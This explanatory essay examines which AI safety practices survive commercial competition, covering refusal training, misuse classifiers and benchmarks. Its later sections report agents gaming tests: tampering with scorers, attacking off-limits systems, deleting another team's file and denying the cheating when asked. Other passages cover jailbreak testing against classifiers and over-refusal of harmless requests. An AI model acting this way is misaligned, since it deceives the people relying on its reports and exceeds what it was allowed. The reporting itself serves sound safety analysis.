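# Which AI safety practices survive competition, and whether safety-focused companies can raise industry norms

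## How competition acts on a safety measure

AI safety practices are the steps developers take to keep their AI systems from causing harm. A developer may train a model to decline dangerous requests, test it for weeks before release, publish the results, let outsiders inspect its work, or promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous to handle. Much of this is voluntary, and the companies deciding whether to do it compete hard with one another.

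OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They compete with Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose models are often "open-weight" (anyone can download and run them). *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes the companies as racing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, and sometimes just the best test scores. They also compete for money. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), although growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. Cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding the American companies' commercial advantage, according to *AI safety legislation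 has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Many writers expect competition to weaken safety across the board. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. But the only mechanism it gives is pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. That argument is about time, and it applies much less to a measure that takes a few days or one that customers would miss. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), by contrast, writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern, even as the race speeds up.

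*Race intensity* is how much a developer expects to lose for each week it falls behind its rivals. If each week of delay cost Anthropic one percent of a week's sales, its race intensity would be about $13 million. In a *race to the bottom*, rivals cut safety because each fears falling behind the others. In a *race to the top*, rivals raise safety because customers, recruits, the press or lawmakers reward the company that does more. The *alignment tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended.

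The intensity of competition can change quickly. In August 2026 Siegler compared the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, where there was little overtaking even though nobody had formally agreed to slow down. A month later The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had called for an industry-wide slowdown shortly before. The report, which relies on three unnamed sources, is evidence of pressure to release but does not show that Anthropic cut any safety work.

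### When safety pays

Economists expect makers of ordinary products to invest in safety when neglecting it would cost them money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI. If a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers know too, either before the sale or from seeing what goes wrong afterwards, then buyers who care about safety will avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it. The company also risks lawsuits, burdensome regulation and damage to its reputation. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, it has good commercial reasons to be careful.

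All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and they thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries. One reason is that buyers cannot evaluate the safety of a neural network, just as airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software. Buyers could wait and count the accidents, but that is a poor method if one of them may be irreversible. Developers can also misjudge their own systems, and an overconfident company will underinvest in safety.

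The other problem is that the victims of an unsafe product are often not its buyers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. They expect firms to spend too little on preventing it, because the firm pays for prevention while others get most of the benefit. In AI, a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts the accused rather than the court that bought it. Incentives weaken further when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

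A company cannot pay out more than it has, so Askell and colleagues expect it to give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. Insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning from Anthropic's share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover.

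None of this makes competition the enemy of safety as such. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one developer sells access to a language model and several competing firms build products on it. His example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer unqualified legal advice costs the agency money or reputation, and each agency can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training. In the model, an agency's cost per unit of output is

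a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety-training data, b is the size of the accident cost that more data can remove, and β is how fast it falls. The term a covers the costs that would remain with a perfectly trained model. An agency that lowers its own costs takes business from its rivals, and the more alike their products are, the more it takes. So competition generally leads the agencies to invest *more* in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer upstream may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not return to it the full value of its safety work.

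The result depends on who bears the losses from an accident. In Tsoy's model, agencies bear the losses from their own mistakes, and the model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. The model is good evidence that competition can reduce a chatbot's minor errors, but it has no bearing on whether competition makes a developer more careful to prevent a pandemic.

### Four questions to ask of a measure

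This economics suggests four things to find out about any safety measure before predicting what competition will do to it.

1. Who benefits, the paying customer or third parties?
2. Can buyers see whether the developer has taken the measure?
3. How much time does it take?
4. Does a court or regulator punish its absence?

Customers may benefit from a safety measure but be unable to tell whether they are getting it, in which case a developer can quietly cut back on it. A measure that protects only people who aren't customers can still survive if a regulator fines companies for leaving it out. Askell and colleagues make the same point about drug companies, which, like AI developers, profit from being first but do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level that most people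 accept.

The time a safety measure takes should be considered separately from the money it costs, because a delay hurts a company more as competition intensifies, while a salary costs the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that delaying a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

### A keep-or-drop rule

A simple rule puts the four answers together. It is an illustration made for this text, not a finding from the literature. A developer keeps a safety measure while

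v − c > r × d

Here v is what the measure earns or saves the developer, c is its direct cost, d is the delay it causes in weeks, and r is the loss per week of delay, which is the race intensity. Visible benefits to customers raise v, as do the fines and damages the measure averts. Benefits to third parties count only if someone makes the developer pay for failing to provide them.

The table shows a developer's net gain from keeping each of two safety measures, using invented figures. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, earns or saves the developer $50 million, costs $10 million and takes half a week. Extra testing before release earns or saves $5 million, costs $3 million and takes four weeks.

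| Race intensity (r) | Refusal training | A month of extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +39.9 | +1.2 |
| 10 | +35 | −38 |
| 100 | −10 | −398 |

Both measures pay for themselves in a slow market. As competition intensifies, the developer drops the month of testing once r passes 0.5, but keeps refusal training until r reaches 80. The break-even value of r is (v − c) / d, so a measure that takes no time survives any race as long as it covers its direct cost.

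At a given race intensity, some safety measures are *commercially complementary*, meaning they earn or save the developer more than they cost, including the cost of delay. Competition favours keeping these measures. A measure is *costly* if the developer bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

Liability can lead a developer to keep a measure it would otherwise drop. Suppose the month of testing also spares outsiders an expected $200 million in harm. That doesn't change the developer's calculation, so it still drops the testing at 0.5. If courts would make it pay for half of that harm, v rises from 5 to 105 and the break-even point rises to 25.5.

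The direct cost c can include lost sales as well as wages and computing. EconoTimes reported that customers Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, and that tighter enforcement could slow its growth (*Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). The figure includes ordinary breaches of contract as well as dangerous use, so enforcing the safety rules alone would probably cost less.

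### Why each developer watches the others

Race intensity measures the loss from falling behind, so it depends on what rivals do. If every developer spends a month on testing, nobody falls behind and r × d falls almost to zero.

Suppose r is 2 and whatever a slower developer loses, its one rival gains. If both test, each gains 2. If only one tests, it loses 6 and the other gains 8. If neither tests, both get 0. Each does better by skipping the test, whatever the other chooses, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2 each. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and it can start a race to the bottom among companies that would all prefer to be careful. They expect the problem to be worse when the front-runners are close together.

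With these figures, a developer does better by skipping the test even if it is certain its rival will test. If the faster developer gained nothing from the other's delay, testing would be the better choice for any developer that thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to test. Askell and colleagues list a smaller gain from defecting among five factors that favour cooperation. The others are greater trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, and a larger shared loss if nobody cooperates. The researchers also say that treating this as a one-off game is too pessimistic, since real companies meet again with each new model and can return favours or retaliate.

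Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter developers from working together on safety even when the public would benefit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are nonetheless planning a joint safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

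The analysis also assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulations to settle. If these advantages are large, r is small and even slow measures survive. AI companies do not act as if they were large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to automate its own research.

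### What the rule leaves out

The value of v depends on what buyers can see, though the rule treats it as a given. A month of testing may win a developer contracts if customers can compare the results with a competitor's, but it earns nothing if nobody hears of it. A company can therefore raise v by making its safety work visible, and hopes for a race to the top depend largely on that possibility.

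Managers may also have values of their own. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to study a kind of worst case, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives managers room to keep a safety measure that loses money, but it is unclear how much of that room they will use. Mowshowitz finds little in the prospectus about the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

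Employees also have values and can act on them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Thorbecke's column also describes both companies as under pressure from their staff. This pressure is partly commercial, because the companies compete for researchers. Felstead cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one person away from Apple. When researchers are this expensive, a developer that loses some of them over a skipped test also loses money, so v includes some of what its staff believe about safety.

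## Refusal training and misuse filters

The table in the last section used invented figures for refusal training. Real ones are scarce, but OpenAI published similar figures in 2022, when its researchers measured how much people preferred a model trained on human feedback and how much computing the training took. They were teaching the model to follow instructions, but the same method can teach refusals, so the two kinds of training share most of their costs.

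### How a model learns to decline

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model continues whatever the user types, so it may respond to a question with more questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models also reproduce the misinformation and abuse in their training data, because they were trained only to predict text.

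Developers turn a base model into an assistant in three steps:

1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Steps 2 and 3 together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback.

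Models learn to refuse dangerous requests from sample answers that decline them and from raters who rank refusals above helpful answers. For harmless requests, raters must rank the helpful answer higher, or the model learns to refuse whenever a topic sounds risky, which is known as over-refusal.

An AI model can do much of the raters' work. The developer writes a list of principles, often called a constitution, and a model judges which of two answers follows it better. This makes training data much cheaper. According to *From Tokens To Agents*, OpenAI used roughly 13,000 human-written examples in 2022, while modern systems often train on millions, including machine-written ones.

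### What InstructGPT showed

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the three steps to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with worked examples. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

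The training was cheap. The final run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, and training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the extra cost was under 2%. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second.)

After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one test of commonsense reasoning but still did worse on translation and two reading tests. The researchers noted that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

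Under the keep-or-drop rule, v was large and c was small. The study is fairly good evidence that buyers would want the trained model because its prompts came from paying customers' field of work, although it measured raters' preferences rather than sales.

InstructGPT is much weaker evidence about refusals, because the training that paid for itself in 2022 taught the model to follow instructions, not to refuse harmful ones. OpenAI let it answer harmful requests and left refusal for later work. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction, and when asked for toxic text it was more toxic than GPT-3.

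Refusal training also has a commercial case, though a narrower one. Raters judged InstructGPT's answers more suitable for a customer-service assistant, and businesses don't want chatbots that insult people. Once a developer has paid for the raters, the reward model and the training run, adding refusals to the data costs little more. This explains why ordinary refusals survive competition, but not why a developer would work hard to stop a determined expert from misusing its model.

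Later work suggests that safety training need not make a model less capable, but that the training alone is weak protection against misuse. Anthropic recently had Claude train models, without human help, to correct ten categories of alignment failure. Claude found a fix for each that did not degrade the model's capabilities, according to a summary that accompanies Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that Claude on its own blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

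### Filters against chemical and biological weapons

A *misuse classifier* is a separate model that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic built its best-known classifiers to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Customer demand is a hard way to explain why these filters survive. A customer who uses Claude to write contracts gains nothing when it refuses to help someone else make a nerve agent. The filters benefit third parties, and the customer notices them only when they block something harmless. Companies also have little legal incentive to keep them. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them voluntarily and that no legal guardrails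 exist against such use.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the filters work. Anthropic's researchers wrote a constitution listing permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and rephrased these to add variety, then used them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other scores Claude's answer token by token and stops it if the score passes a threshold. The training data also includes many harmless examples to reduce false alarms.

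Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. Sharma and colleagues had made practicality a design requirement alongside security, so they built a more practical version. Compared with an unprotected model, it cut the success rate of the 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected model, and one entry succeeded with a universal jailbreak.

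Anthropic activated filters of this kind in May 2025, as required by its Responsible Scaling Policy (its published safety framework). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company was then narrowly targeting the most pernicious misuse and wasn't trying to block everything (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

### How the cost fell

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computing the filters need and make them harder to evade. They first replaced the classifier that read only the request with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and answer together. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it used 50% more computing.

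They then put a small classifier that takes little compute in front of a larger one. The small one screens everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. It can raise many false alarms, because the larger classifier checks them before the user sees a refusal.

In the final design, screening adds almost no computation. A very simple classifier, called a "probe", uses numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether to block the exchange.

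| Design | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, since the original paper, the extra computing the classifiers need has fallen from 23.7% to roughly 1%, and refusals of harmless requests have fallen from 0.38% to 0.05%.

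The computing figure is well supported. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the old one, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The fall in refusals is smaller than it appears. The older system's 0.38% figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers ran the older design on real traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so on the same measure the new system cut refusals by about a third. On either measure, very few customers would have noticed the filter.

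The table also shows that the engineers accepted a slightly higher refusal rate on real traffic in the final design, which needs only an eighth of the computing the previous version did.

### Who uses such filters

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and, if it does, triggers a check that uses more computation. Anthropic (2026) writes in a post on the third version of its safety framework that "some companies" have installed bioweapon classifiers like its own, but doesn't name them.

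The evidence on other developers is less direct. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven independent experts to grade nine developers, using evidence gathered up to early June. The index's "current harms" category includes safety benchmarks and how well developers protect safeguards from users who retrain a model.

| Developer | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|
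| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

These grades combine many things, including privacy and military use, so an F does not prove that a company has no misuse filter. Alibaba, for example, does safety work in both the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team. But none of the three Chinese developers has published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. The institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to its release decisions. xAI could therefore probably remove any filters it runs without breaking its own rules. The public evidence for dedicated bioweapon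 filters is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Developers can't enforce a misuse filter on an open-weight model. The filter is normally a separate classifier running on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights (a trained model's parameters) can run the model on their own machine without it. Refusal training does come with the download because it changes the weights themselves, but a user can retrain the model to undo it. Ordinary users won't bother, so refusal training still prevents casual misuse. It offers little protection against capable people with bad intentions, whom the bioweapon filters are meant to stop.

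Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it would be hard to limit harmful uses of open-source models without regulation, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut off abusers. They acknowledged the drawback that a few companies then decide what everyone else may do.

Filters on a closed model such as Claude accomplish little against an attacker who can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Competition can therefore make a filter less useful even if no company removes one. Anthropic also worries about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers and may release it without safeguards. It has built classifiers to detect this too. These classifiers protect Anthropic's sales as well as the public, so it would have reason to keep them even if it cared only about profit.

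### Customers who want fewer refusals

Until 2026 the filters covered a narrow range of subjects, and few customers ran into them. That changed in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. The company was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapon questions was enough, so it routed most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, from Fable 5 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

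Anthropic reported that this "fallback" happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, the filters now covered more subjects, and the user still got an answer. But the affected customers were concentrated in a few professions, and the best model was close to unusable for them.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. This has a commercial cost, since buyers use such tests to compare models.

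Anthropic offers the same model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The filters' alignment tax on that kind of work was therefore roughly five percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, so Anthropic could accept the loss and stay well ahead. A developer level with its rivals would find five points much harder to give up.

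Anthropic began to loosen the filters within about two months. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* called the change a careful bet.

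Anthropic reduced interventions by its cybersecurity filters by around a further 60% with Fable 5.1, which it presented as a response to customer feedback. Some of the reduction came from greater accuracy, and some came from a rule change that let customers use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Unlike the gain in accuracy, the rule change might reduce safety, although it also helps the people who repair the software.

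Customers had also objected to a related safeguard, Anthropic's requirement that businesses using its strongest models let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the data partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. By the launch of Fable 5.1, it had worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement that stores the data on their own cloud systems. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use the model without any data retention.

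Yet Anthropic did not give way everywhere. The Fable 5.1 system card (the report on a model's tests and risks) says the cybersecurity filters keep a wide safety margin and will still block some harmless uses. They also trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. So the strictness of the filters still depends on the danger as well as on complaints.

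Vetting lets Anthropic recover some of the lost business by selling to the professionals its filter most inconveniences, while keeping a broad filter for the public. When Anthropic activated its weapons filters in 2025, it reported that it was already exempting a few manually checked users. By September 2026 it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists.

### Did the filters survive because buyers want them, or because they are cheap?

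Buyer demand explains instruction-following well and everyday refusals fairly well, but it can't explain the bioweapon filters. Nothing in the record of Fable 5 suggests that customers asked for more blocking, and Anthropic describes customers who wanted less.

Low computing overhead is a better explanation, but it can't be why Anthropic adopted the filters. When Anthropic activated them in May 2025, the published overhead was still 23.7%, and the design that cut this to about 1% came roughly half a year later. The reduction probably helped to keep the filters in place, since Cunningham and colleagues say that the old system's overhead had limited how widely Anthropic could deploy it. Anthropic credits its safety framework with pushing it to build the classifiers, and says it managed this "at reasonable costs".

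Fable 5's filter also burdened biologists. Anthropic accepted this because, by its own estimate, holding the model back until the filters were more precise would have delayed general release by weeks or months. At the illustrative race intensity of $13 million a week, a filter that brings a release forward by eight weeks is worth $104 million. In the keep-or-drop rule, its d is minus eight, so a more intense race makes the filter more attractive.

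Adding a filter saves time only for a developer that would otherwise have held the model back. For a company willing to release without safeguards, v is close to zero, and even a 1% increase in computing is a reason to leave the filter out. This may be why the technique has not obviously spread to every developer, even though it now adds so little computing.

So far, fear of government intervention has not supplied the missing incentive for strict filters. Fable 5 had unusually broad filters, but the US Commerce Department still ordered its suspension within days of release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic later restored access. Developers could not conclude from this episode that strict filters keep regulators away.

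Among developers that have misuse filters, competition seems to affect how much the filters block more than whether they exist. Customers notice a wrongful refusal immediately and can switch to a competitor. If a narrower filter lets through a dangerous answer, the developer may never find out, and the people at risk are mostly not its customers. Developers are therefore under constant pressure to narrow their filters, while any pressure to widen them depends largely on their own tests and rules.

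## Reliability and doing what the user asked

Customers pushed Anthropic to block less, but in other ways they want what safety researchers want. An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as writing software or making purchases. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program wants a working program and an honest account of what the agent did. If buyers abandon agents that deceive or disobey them, competition should make agents more trustworthy.

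Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this case in a social media post on September 15, 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, quotes the core of it: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". The post also mentioned the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His argument has four steps:

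1. People want agents that do what they ask.
2. They notice when an agent does something else, and they stop using it.
3. A misaligned agent therefore costs its developer sales, and the courts add the cost of harm to others.
4. So each company has reason enough to make its own models safe, at its own pace, without an agreement.

Zuckerberg didn't name any other company, but he wrote days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported the proposal.

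Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument on the same day at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, though not in reply to Zuckerberg. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so it has an interest in them moving fast. Amodei argued for the slowdown at the same event. He said that even if AI stopped improving, companies would be using only perhaps 5% or 10% of the value it could already provide.

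Zuckerberg's example was Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. He said Meta had delayed it for several months to make it safe and secure, without first asking its rivals to do the same. This counts strongly against the view that competition always eliminates slow safety measures. Under the keep-or-drop rule, a twelve-week delay makes sense only if the developer gains more than twelve times what it loses per week. Meta apparently judged that it would. But a consumer agent that leaks its user's data or spends the user's money harms the person who can delete it, so the market argument should work best in this case. The only account of the delay is also Zuckerberg's, and he gave it while arguing against a slowdown.

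### Which kinds of safety come with capability

A broader version of the market argument holds that models become safer as they become more capable, so a race for capability is also a race for safety. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues tested this idea in *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They asked which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability.

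They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where each z is the model's standardised score on one test and each w is that test's weight. A statistical method called principal component analysis chose the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. This one number captured about three quarters of the variation in the scores.
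3. They ranked the models by C and again by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and tests of whether a model can recognise what most people consider wrong. Resistance to jailbreaks and freedom from social bias were much less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues called the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and urged safety researchers to work on properties that do not improve simply because models become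 more capable.

If a safety property comes with capability, it can survive any amount of competition, because developers acquire it while building something they would sell anyway. Someone has to decide to fund the other safety properties.

A weakness of this method is that the companies with the most computing power often do the most safety training too, so a safety score can rise with capability without capability being the cause. Most of the benchmarks also consist of questions for chatbots, while much of today's concern is about agents that work unsupervised. Two newer sets of measurements, on cheating and on guessing, are closer to what Zuckerberg described.

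### Agents that cheat

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a program usually does the scoring. If the scoring has a loophole, training can reward the agent for exploiting it. This is called reward hacking. For example, an agent might delete a failing software test instead of fixing the bug that made it fail.

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published results for 20 models and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

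The scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

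| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

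The best results support Zuckerberg's view. The seven models that cheat least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete as hard as any other company. Anthropic's cheating rate also fell by about ten percentage points from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but Opus 5's rate is well above that range.

Customer demand may not fully explain OpenAI's work to reduce cheating. The company had another reason after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

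The worst results fit his argument less well. Google and xAI were both selling agents that cheated in more than half of their runs. Buyers also care about price and speed, and some may have accepted the cheating in return for a cheaper or faster agent. Many probably didn't know about it, since most safety data still comes from the developers. The tracker has now made the figures public, which allows a fair test of the market argument. If Zuckerberg is right, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash should lose customers, or their successors should cheat much less.

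Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had already found cheating in the summer, including by models from the two companies that now do best. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, agents had to break into simulated systems and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. Some searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems that were off limits, or probed the testing software for the answer.

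The institute tested each of five models 475 times. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The rate therefore didn't fall steadily from one OpenAI model to the next, at least until the summer. These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because the assigned tasks were different and included breaking into systems.

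*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's testers also asked the models whether they had cheated, and most would not admit it. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either. The institute warned against inferring a human-like intention to deceive, but a customer who relies on the agent's own report is misled either way. This weakens the second step of Zuckerberg's argument, because customers can't punish cheating they don't know about.

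### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A user who asks a factual question wants a correct answer or, failing that, to be told that the model doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how well models do this with 3,000 private questions. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer.

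Guessing rates vary widely between models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 15% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and in late October it reported 4% for the same model. It introduced a new version of its overall index in between, so changes in the testing may explain part of that fall.

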